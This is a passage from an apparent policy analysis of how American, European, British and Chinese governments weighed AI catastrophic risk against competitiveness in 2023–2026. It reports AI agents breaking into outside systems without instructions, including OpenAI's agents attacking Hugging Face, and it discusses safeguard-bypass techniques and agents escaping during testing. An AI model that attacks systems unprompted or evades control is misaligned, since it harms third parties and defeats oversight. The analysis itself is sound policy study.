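There is little evidence about why Biden cared. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. Reed's anecdote dates from the time of the signing, and most of it concerns fakery. Biden also gave up little by signing the order, because companies could continue training once they had reported.

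Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Very few models had come near the threshold by then, so nobody learned whether the reports would have changed any official's decision.

### A testing centre with three names

Biden's administration also created the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre inside the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before release. Trump kept the centre, but in June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

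In 2025, the focus on "demonstrable" risks favoured misuse over loss of control, which was still largely a forecast. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also recommended research into how to understand and control advanced systems. The administration revoked the order but kept the centre, so it probably did not think all talk of AI risk was nonsense.

The centre has since received a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what testing the centre now does, and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). The answers matter because officials later cited the centre's assessments to defend their most forceful action against a developer.

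### The order of June 2026

The law firm Lewis Brisbois calls Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing, a "notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow innovation, and attributes the change to the arrival of new frontier models. Trump had pulled an earlier version because of worries that it would make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. These two decisions are unusually direct evidence that Trump weighed security against competitiveness, and that security was important enough for him to sign a second version.

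The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates based only on their hacking abilities. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it was excellent at designing biological viruses or often disobeyed its developers. Developers who take part let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. They don't have to wait to use it internally.

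Much of the rest is about defending computers. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into systems. American computer crime law generally requires intent, so this instruction applies much more easily to a human hacker than to a developer whose AI agents attack a third party's systems without being told to.

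Several of these tasks went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. WilmerHale expects Congress to examine how staffing and budget cuts have weakened that agency. The government may care about preventing cyberattacks, but it has not put that ahead of its other aims, since it gave the agency more work while cutting its staff and budget.

Officials finished the testing framework by Trump's deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the text, and that the main developers had seen no details before officials briefed them.

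### The Pentagon's label

The "supply chain risk" label that Hegseth gave Anthropic comes from a law that Congress wrote to protect military systems from adversaries who might sabotage them by tampering with a supplier's products. Hegseth formally applied the label in March, reportedly its first public use against an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic challenged it in two courts. A federal judge paused the designation with a preliminary injunction in one case, but an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it in the other. The main lawsuit was still running in July.

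This dispute was partly about safety. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic said they were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Officials could reasonably object to a private company setting limits on the armed forces, which is arguably Congress's job. But they could have resolved that objection by choosing another supplier. The label went further by threatening Anthropic's business with military contractors.

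The officials' later behaviour makes it unlikely that they applied the label because they feared sabotage. In April, the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, reportedly in part because extra users would leave less capacity for the government. People who feared that Anthropic's products were compromised would hardly want more of them. The label was more likely a punishment or a bargaining tool, and it is weak evidence of how the Pentagon rates the risk of catastrophe.

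### The suspension of Fable 5

The temporary ban covered Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Lutnick ordered it by letter on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. He required a licence before any foreign national could have access, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. His department lifted the ban on 30 June.

His stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. He did not explain what the services would do with the models. Anthropic believed the real trigger was a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique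 had turned up only minor, known flaws, which GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing this down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before, though Just Security notes that it had often restricted chip exports to China through the same type of letter. In these "is informed" letters, officials privately tell one company that it needs a licence.

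It is doubtful that the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined list of countries, whereas he restricted every foreign national. A more basic problem is that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it reveals the technology. People who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions without seeing the weights.

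Commerce could reply that a foreign developer might collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy, known as distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same regulations exempt a program's machine-readable code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A classification for model weights would have given the government a stronger case. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have created one, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

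The decision was also hasty by the standards of export licensing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. He added that the testing centre was responsible for such assessments. However, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before the release. If both accounts are true, officials changed their minds within three days, and the public doesn't know what they learned in that time.

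Two facts suggest that officials were not simply worried about misuse. First, Americans could legally have kept their access, even though an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign spy. This may only reflect the choice of law, since export controls were the quickest tool available and can only restrict foreigners. Second, officials did not restrict GPT-5.5, which is consistent with the administration pursuing its quarrel with Anthropic.

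OpenAI's experience suggests that officials had reasons to intervene besides the quarrel. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Altman did not object to extensive testing, but he wrote in a post, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Although OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House than Anthropic was, it still had to delay its full launch. But the government made a request to OpenAI before the launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after the launch. The security concern probably explains why officials intervened in both cases, and the quarrel may explain why they were so much harsher with Anthropic.

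Lutnick eased the ban in stages. On 26 June he let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 and cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Neither side described any technical change to the models. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes a paragraph in which Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic broke its commitments.

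This threat changed the voluntary scheme for every developer, because one that declines to volunteer now knows it could get a letter like Anthropic's. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The ban also had drawbacks for the administration. It took a defensive tool away from allies, and some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI. It contradicted Trump's promise ten days earlier not to stifle innovation. Officials indifferent to the misuse of AI would have had little reason to accept these drawbacks, so the administration seems to give real weight to the danger of foreign hackers in its decisions.

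The government responded much more mildly to a loss of control a few weeks later, when OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions. No federal agency is publicly known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything, whereas a possible loophole in Fable 5 had led to a worldwide shutdown within days. The difference is partly excusable because OpenAI paused some of its work voluntarily, and export law is poorly suited to an accident inside an American company's own tests. But nobody in power had created a better tool, and Trump had abolished the reporting rule that would at least have told officials which large models were in training.

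### Chips for China

Decisions about AI chip sales to China help distinguish between the government's possible motives. An administration that puts trade first will allow the sales, while one that mainly fears China will usually block them. Fear of losing control of AI is also a reason to block them, because a smaller American lead would leave developers less room to be careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The table lists the main decisions of Trump's second term.

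| Date | Decision | Financial effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Nvidia to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed to approved buyers | Government to take 25% of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad; seven companies blacklisted | Fewer foreign customers for restricted chips |

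Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within limits set by Biden. Epoch AI counts it as about 0.15 of an H100, though its fast memory makes it better than that at running trained models. Rivalry explains the April restriction well but the reversal three months later less well, since the chip had not changed. Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, which American industry needed from China. He also argued that the United States wasn't selling its best products and that it wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology.

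The second argument is also about rivalry. David Sacks often said that every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. This argument is weaker for the H200, which counts as roughly one H100 and is powerful enough to train frontier models. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If each counts as one H100, they total about three quarters of the compute that Anthropic was using in December 2025. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the time, so the approved chips would have nearly doubled China's legal stock if they had shipped.

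At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the approved sales would bring in about $26 billion, of which the government would get $6.6 billion. These sums and Huang's months of lobbying make trade the best explanation for the H200 decision. Fear of catastrophe explains it poorly, because officials who feared one would at least have asked the buyers for assurances about safe use, and no such condition is publicly known.

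The approvals are also hard to reconcile with the ban on Fable 5. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba by 11 May. A month later, Lutnick cut off every foreigner from Fable 5 for fear of Chinese military intelligence. The Pentagon now lists both Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies, and Tencent could have used its approved chips to build a model with no American safeguards.

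The federal government tightened its policy in November 2026, after a scandal. *The New York Times* had reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vance pressed its members to do so. On the day he returned, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. Commerce had earlier investigated Megaspeed for smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. The case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

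The scandal also strengthened a push in Congress to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Amodei supports three such bills, and Lau and colleagues name four that lawmakers were drawing text from: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. By the start of December, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported including chip restrictions in the final defence bill.

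Rivalry with China explains the chip bills almost completely, and none of them is meant to slow an American developer. A legislator worried about losing control of AI might also vote for them to protect the American lead, so a large majority would not show how many legislators have that worry. A vote on limiting big training runs inside the United States, or on requiring developers to report them, would be a better test because such a rule would be useless against China.

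### The Accord, the Force and the trade commission

After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump and six executives signed a one-page agreement that addressed loss of control over AI, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, although Microsoft and Amazon own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

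The signatories promised four checks. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not unintentionally break into other systems. Second, an internal team should test whether the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor should test it again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive both sets of findings and see that problems are fixed.

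The clause about unintended break-ins is the Trump administration's clearest acknowledgement that a model may do harm nobody asked for, but it has no legal force. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text sets no common testing method.

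OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the Accord added little to their commitments. It could matter more for Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies, which had made no such promise. The signatories also accepted that its measures might later become law. The government made no concessions. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

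Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. Trump did not say what powers the force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The force will also look at how companies report AI break-ins and how the government could respond better under existing laws, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters.

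The Force's membership suggests what it will emphasise. Clayton, who leads the Force, runs the intelligence agencies and has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Emil Michael oversees Pentagon research. Scott Kupor, who manages the federal workforce, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The firm is one of the main backers of the campaign against separate state laws. None of the leaders named in the announcement comes from the testing centre.

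Andrew Ferguson, another member, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition and misleading claims. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating AI developers across the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face, which would mean the attack did not prompt it. The commission can punish companies for deceiving customers, so it could in principle take legal action over a broken safety promise, but that power would not apply to a dangerous model whose developer had been honest about the danger.

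### Congress since the midterms

Congress had passed no law on frontier models before the November elections. A few senators were still trying to pass one in mid-September, just after Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, but Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone.

The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. The old Congress sits until then, and its members have mostly made proposals and requests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance legislation on permits for energy projects and on how data centres affect electricity bills. In the House, more than two dozen members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans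 to help write bills and to assess what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions.

Some of the new proposals deal directly with loss of control. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and other safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than New York's 72-hour limit, but the companies are free to ignore the request. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee in charge, wants enforceable federal standards and independent audits before release.

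These legislators give up little by making proposals that Trump can veto. With 56 seats in the Senate, the Democrats need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. In the House, where they hold at least 259 seats, an override would take up to 31 Republicans. Their own leaders may also be an obstacle, since Semafor reported that some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take business from their committees. Giving up jurisdiction to get such a panel would be better evidence of a chair's concern than introducing a bill.

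The new majorities can do some things without Trump's signature. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), Jones Walker lists hearings, subpoenas and control over agencies' budgets, and expects the voluntary testing scheme to be among the first subjects of oversight. A committee could subpoena the risk assessment that Kessler said lay behind the order to Anthropic. Its date, and whether anyone wrote a similar one about OpenAI's agents in July, would settle much of the argument about what Lutnick feared.

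## What Europe, Britain and China have done

Lutnick could shut down Fable 5 worldwide with one letter because Anthropic is an American company. European, British and Chinese officials don't have that power over the leading American developers, though they can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets. Europe, Britain and China also have much less frontier compute, so slowing frontier development would hurt their industries less. Europe may therefore pass a strict law because it is concerned about catastrophe, or only because it has few frontier developers to protect.

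### Four summits

Governments held four large summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. The hosts called the first a "Safety" summit, the third an "Action" summit and the fourth an "Impact" summit. The summits' declarations changed in a similar way.

| Summit | What the declaration contained on catastrophic risk | Who refused to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | None of the 28 countries attending |
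| Seoul, May 2024 | Biological and chemical weapons; models that evade human oversight or copy themselves | China (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, February 2025 | A general wish for safe AI, no mention of catastrophe | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general wish for secure and robust AI, no mention of catastrophe | None of the major powers |

The Seoul statement was the most specific. Ministers agreed to work on common thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and they wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

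A government's signature on a summit declaration is a poor guide to whether it was worried about AI safety. Britain said it refused to sign in Paris partly because the text did too little about national security, although critics suspected that it wanted to please Trump. The United States signed in New Delhi, even though the head of its delegation there rejected any global governance of AI. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, probably because it required so little of them.

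None of the four declarations committed its signatories to anything. The first summit did have two lasting results. Britain set up a testing institute, and the governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His group still warned about loss of control in the second edition, published in the same month as the New Delhi summit. Governments were therefore still hearing about catastrophic risks when they dropped them from their declarations.

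### The European Union's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of "general-purpose models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

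In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how a developer can comply. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta is still bound by the law and has to show compliance in some other way.

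European governments nearly dropped these duties. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation. Mistral, a promising French developer, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both warned that the rules would hold them back. The negotiators kept the duties but set a threshold that GPT-4 exceeded and no European model did at the time, so Europe's first binding rules on catastrophic risk applied almost entirely to American companies.

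Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue, the maximum fine could be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

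A large fine was unlikely in the first few months, because the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing one. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission may have made early requests for documents privately, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that officials are idle.

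The summer's break-ins are a better early test. Developers who follow the code should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian one. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening scientists, but AI agents can escape most easily during research and testing. If the Commission reads the exemption broadly, its strongest powers will apply only after the most dangerous stage is over.

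While these powers were coming into force, the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The duties were due to start in August 2026. Most will now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. European businesses had also lobbied hard for a delay.

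This combination could reflect a decision to put preventing catastrophe ahead of preventing unfair hiring software, or only a wish to protect European industry. The high-risk duties affect thousands of European companies, whereas the duties for the largest models affect a handful of developers, most of them American. The postponement therefore shows that European leaders will delay safety rules that are expensive for European companies, but it doesn't show how they rank catastrophic risk.

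The EU made another concession in February 2025, when the Commission abandoned a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. In the same week von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for very large European AI data centres. If one of those sites produces a leading European model, the Commission will have to decide whether to restrict a company it helped create, and that decision would be much better evidence of its priorities.

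European leaders kept the requirements for large models despite American pressure, which is the clearest sign that they accept some cost. In 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. His main targets were digital taxes and rules on online platforms, but the EU took a risk by keeping any rule that American developers disliked.

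### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak seems to have become interested in catastrophic risk within a few weeks. In a March 2023 policy paper, his government promised light regulation and wrote little about extinction. On 24 May he met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and the official account mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced the Bletchley summit.

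Some of the people around Sunak already held this view. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised him and helped to organise the summit. Ian Hogarth, another investor, had written in April that the race to build "God-like AI" should slow down, and in June Sunak's government appointed him to lead a new £100 million AI taskforce. Sunak's change of direction shows that arguments can persuade a government even without an accident, at least if they come from people it trusts.

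Sunak also wanted London to become a centre for AI companies and Britain to have a prominent role in the world after leaving the EU. In October 2023 he warned that humanity might lose control of AI completely, then said Britain would not rush to regulate it. In 2025, after leaving office, he took advisory jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic and promised to give the pay to charity. Those jobs do not show that he expected a reward in 2023, but a politician who hoped to work with technology companies would have had a reason not to regulate them.

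His taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which studies frontier models and tests how easily people can get round their safeguards. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, a name that suited Washington better. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and that July it launched a £15 million programme to fund alignment research.

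The institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, or just under $90 million. Anthropic spends that much on computing for safety research in about six weeks, according to the rough estimate in the account of safety budgets. The institute's money still matters because it pays for experts whose salaries do not come from a developer. Few other governments have a comparable team.

The British institute can test unreleased models only if the companies let it. Leading developers agreed to government testing at Bletchley, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. A licence requirement like Lutnick's, which covered every foreign national, could also cut British testers off from an American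 model.

The tests have changed products. In 2025 the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI fixed some of the software, retrained filters and changed how it enforced its rules. Anthropic said one attack found by government testers led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack. Outside specialists evidently found faults that the companies' own staff had missed, though the companies might eventually have found some of them without help.

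No company is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a launch because of the institute's findings. The institute cannot forbid a launch, and it does not certify models as safe. A developer can release a model despite a result it dislikes, or stop giving the institute access if it expects a bad one. The institute therefore has some influence over how well a company protects a model, but little over whether the company releases it.

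A law could change that. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and that July the government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans, but didn't name a bill. In 2025 ministers delayed the bill, reportedly because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, and then considered a broader one that would also cover copyright. By late November 2026 they had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

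Ministers could argue that legislating too early would damage the voluntary cooperation the institute relies on, but they were also trying to attract American investment. In September 2025 Microsoft alone promised to spend $30 billion in Britain over four years. By funding the institute but delaying the bill, the government accepted a small, predictable expense and avoided a potentially large one. Its concern about catastrophe seems real but weaker than its wish for growth and good relations with Washington.

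### What China's leaders, regulators and companies do

In April 2025 China's Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping told them that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Most of the official account concerned China's need to make its own advanced chips and basic software. The session is better evidence than a speech to foreigners, since Xi was instructing officials who have to carry out his wishes. It also shows that he considered safety and faster development compatible.

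Chinese officials have written about extreme risks in detail. A technical committee under China's internet regulator published a national AI safety framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that future systems could seek power and compete with people for control. But it is only guidance, so a company doesn't break the law by training a model without preparing for these dangers.

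China's binding rules on AI mostly cover the content it produces for the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under the accompanying technical standard, a company tests its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer and at least 95% of those it should refuse, and many of the forbidden topics are political.

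These rules have delayed products. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. The delay shows that China's government can hold back its own companies for months, even during an important race, over a danger it takes seriously. In 2023 its main concern was controlling information, not loss of control over AI.

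The July 2026 rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, deal with another kind of harm. The December 2025 draft would have required a service to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to bring in a person if a user talked about suicide. Such rules may protect lonely people and children, but they have little to do with biological weapons or a model that escapes from its developer.

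Chinese developers publish less about extreme risks than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests, but most of them covered harmful answers and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) an F in its summer 2025 index. It acknowledged that Chinese companies have less reason to publish voluntary policies because national rules already bind them, but those rules do not require the frontier tests that the institute looked for.

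The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, is one of the best Chinese sources on these dangers. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, that sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The lab then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. Chinese researchers know how to run such tests, and some want developers to adopt them. It is much less clear whether a bad result would stop a commercial launch. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers could not withdraw them if a danger were discovered after release.

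### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first conversation about AI during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Including AI in trade talks brings it to the attention of senior officials, but either side could also use safety as leverage over tariffs.

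During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next round was set for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments' official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

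A channel could help stop one government from mistaking a rogue AI's actions for an attack by the other, a danger that came up in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. The summer's break-ins made that danger plausible. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't deliberate. It also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

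Those details determine how much the agreement would demand of each government. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its large developers to report serious incidents, and the two sides would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Congress has not imposed such a duty, so American officials might learn of an accident too late to explain it. A national reporting law would be a more convincing sign of concern about safety than the channel, because companies and officials would have to disclose embarrassing failures.

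Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes an ambitious agenda for November in which China and the US would define and grade major risks. They would also agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if someone failed to report one. Chinese participants said there had been too little time for specifics in September. Bessent had more modest plans, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

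Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This commitment would be broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it. At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI had some bad elements and needed watching.

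The two governments confirmed that they would hold the next round of the dialogue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Public reports do not make clear whether the meeting took place or produced anything.

The talks survived a serious dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued its rule on renting chips abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, though without a major breakthrough. They might have kept talking because they fear an accident. But they also had a trade truce to protect, and the dialogue let them show goodwill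 without committing anyone to slow down. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce will last until 10 January 2027.

### Who has accepted a cost

Of the three, the EU has gone furthest in law. It can fine a model's developer or recall the model over risks that include loss of control, and it has risked a quarrel with the United States by keeping that power. This costs European companies little directly, although their customers could lose access to a useful model or get it late. Restricting a leading American model that European businesses already depended on would be a real economic sacrifice.

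Britain has less computing power to lose. Its best-known public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Anthropic was using more than 200 times that capacity in December 2025. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns the chips it uses and could move the work elsewhere. A strict British law would mainly endanger investment and friendly relations with American companies, and successive governments have been unwilling to take that risk. They have spent a small amount of public money on testing, largely because of catastrophic risk.

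China has much more to lose than Britain because it has far more compute and several developers close behind the American leaders. It has accepted delays in order to control political speech, but has not made companies act on the extreme risks it has described in writing. An international slowdown might also suit China by giving its developers time to catch up, so Xi's support for human control is weak evidence that he would slow them down. Stopping a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be far stronger evidence, because open weights have helped Chinese models spread abroad.
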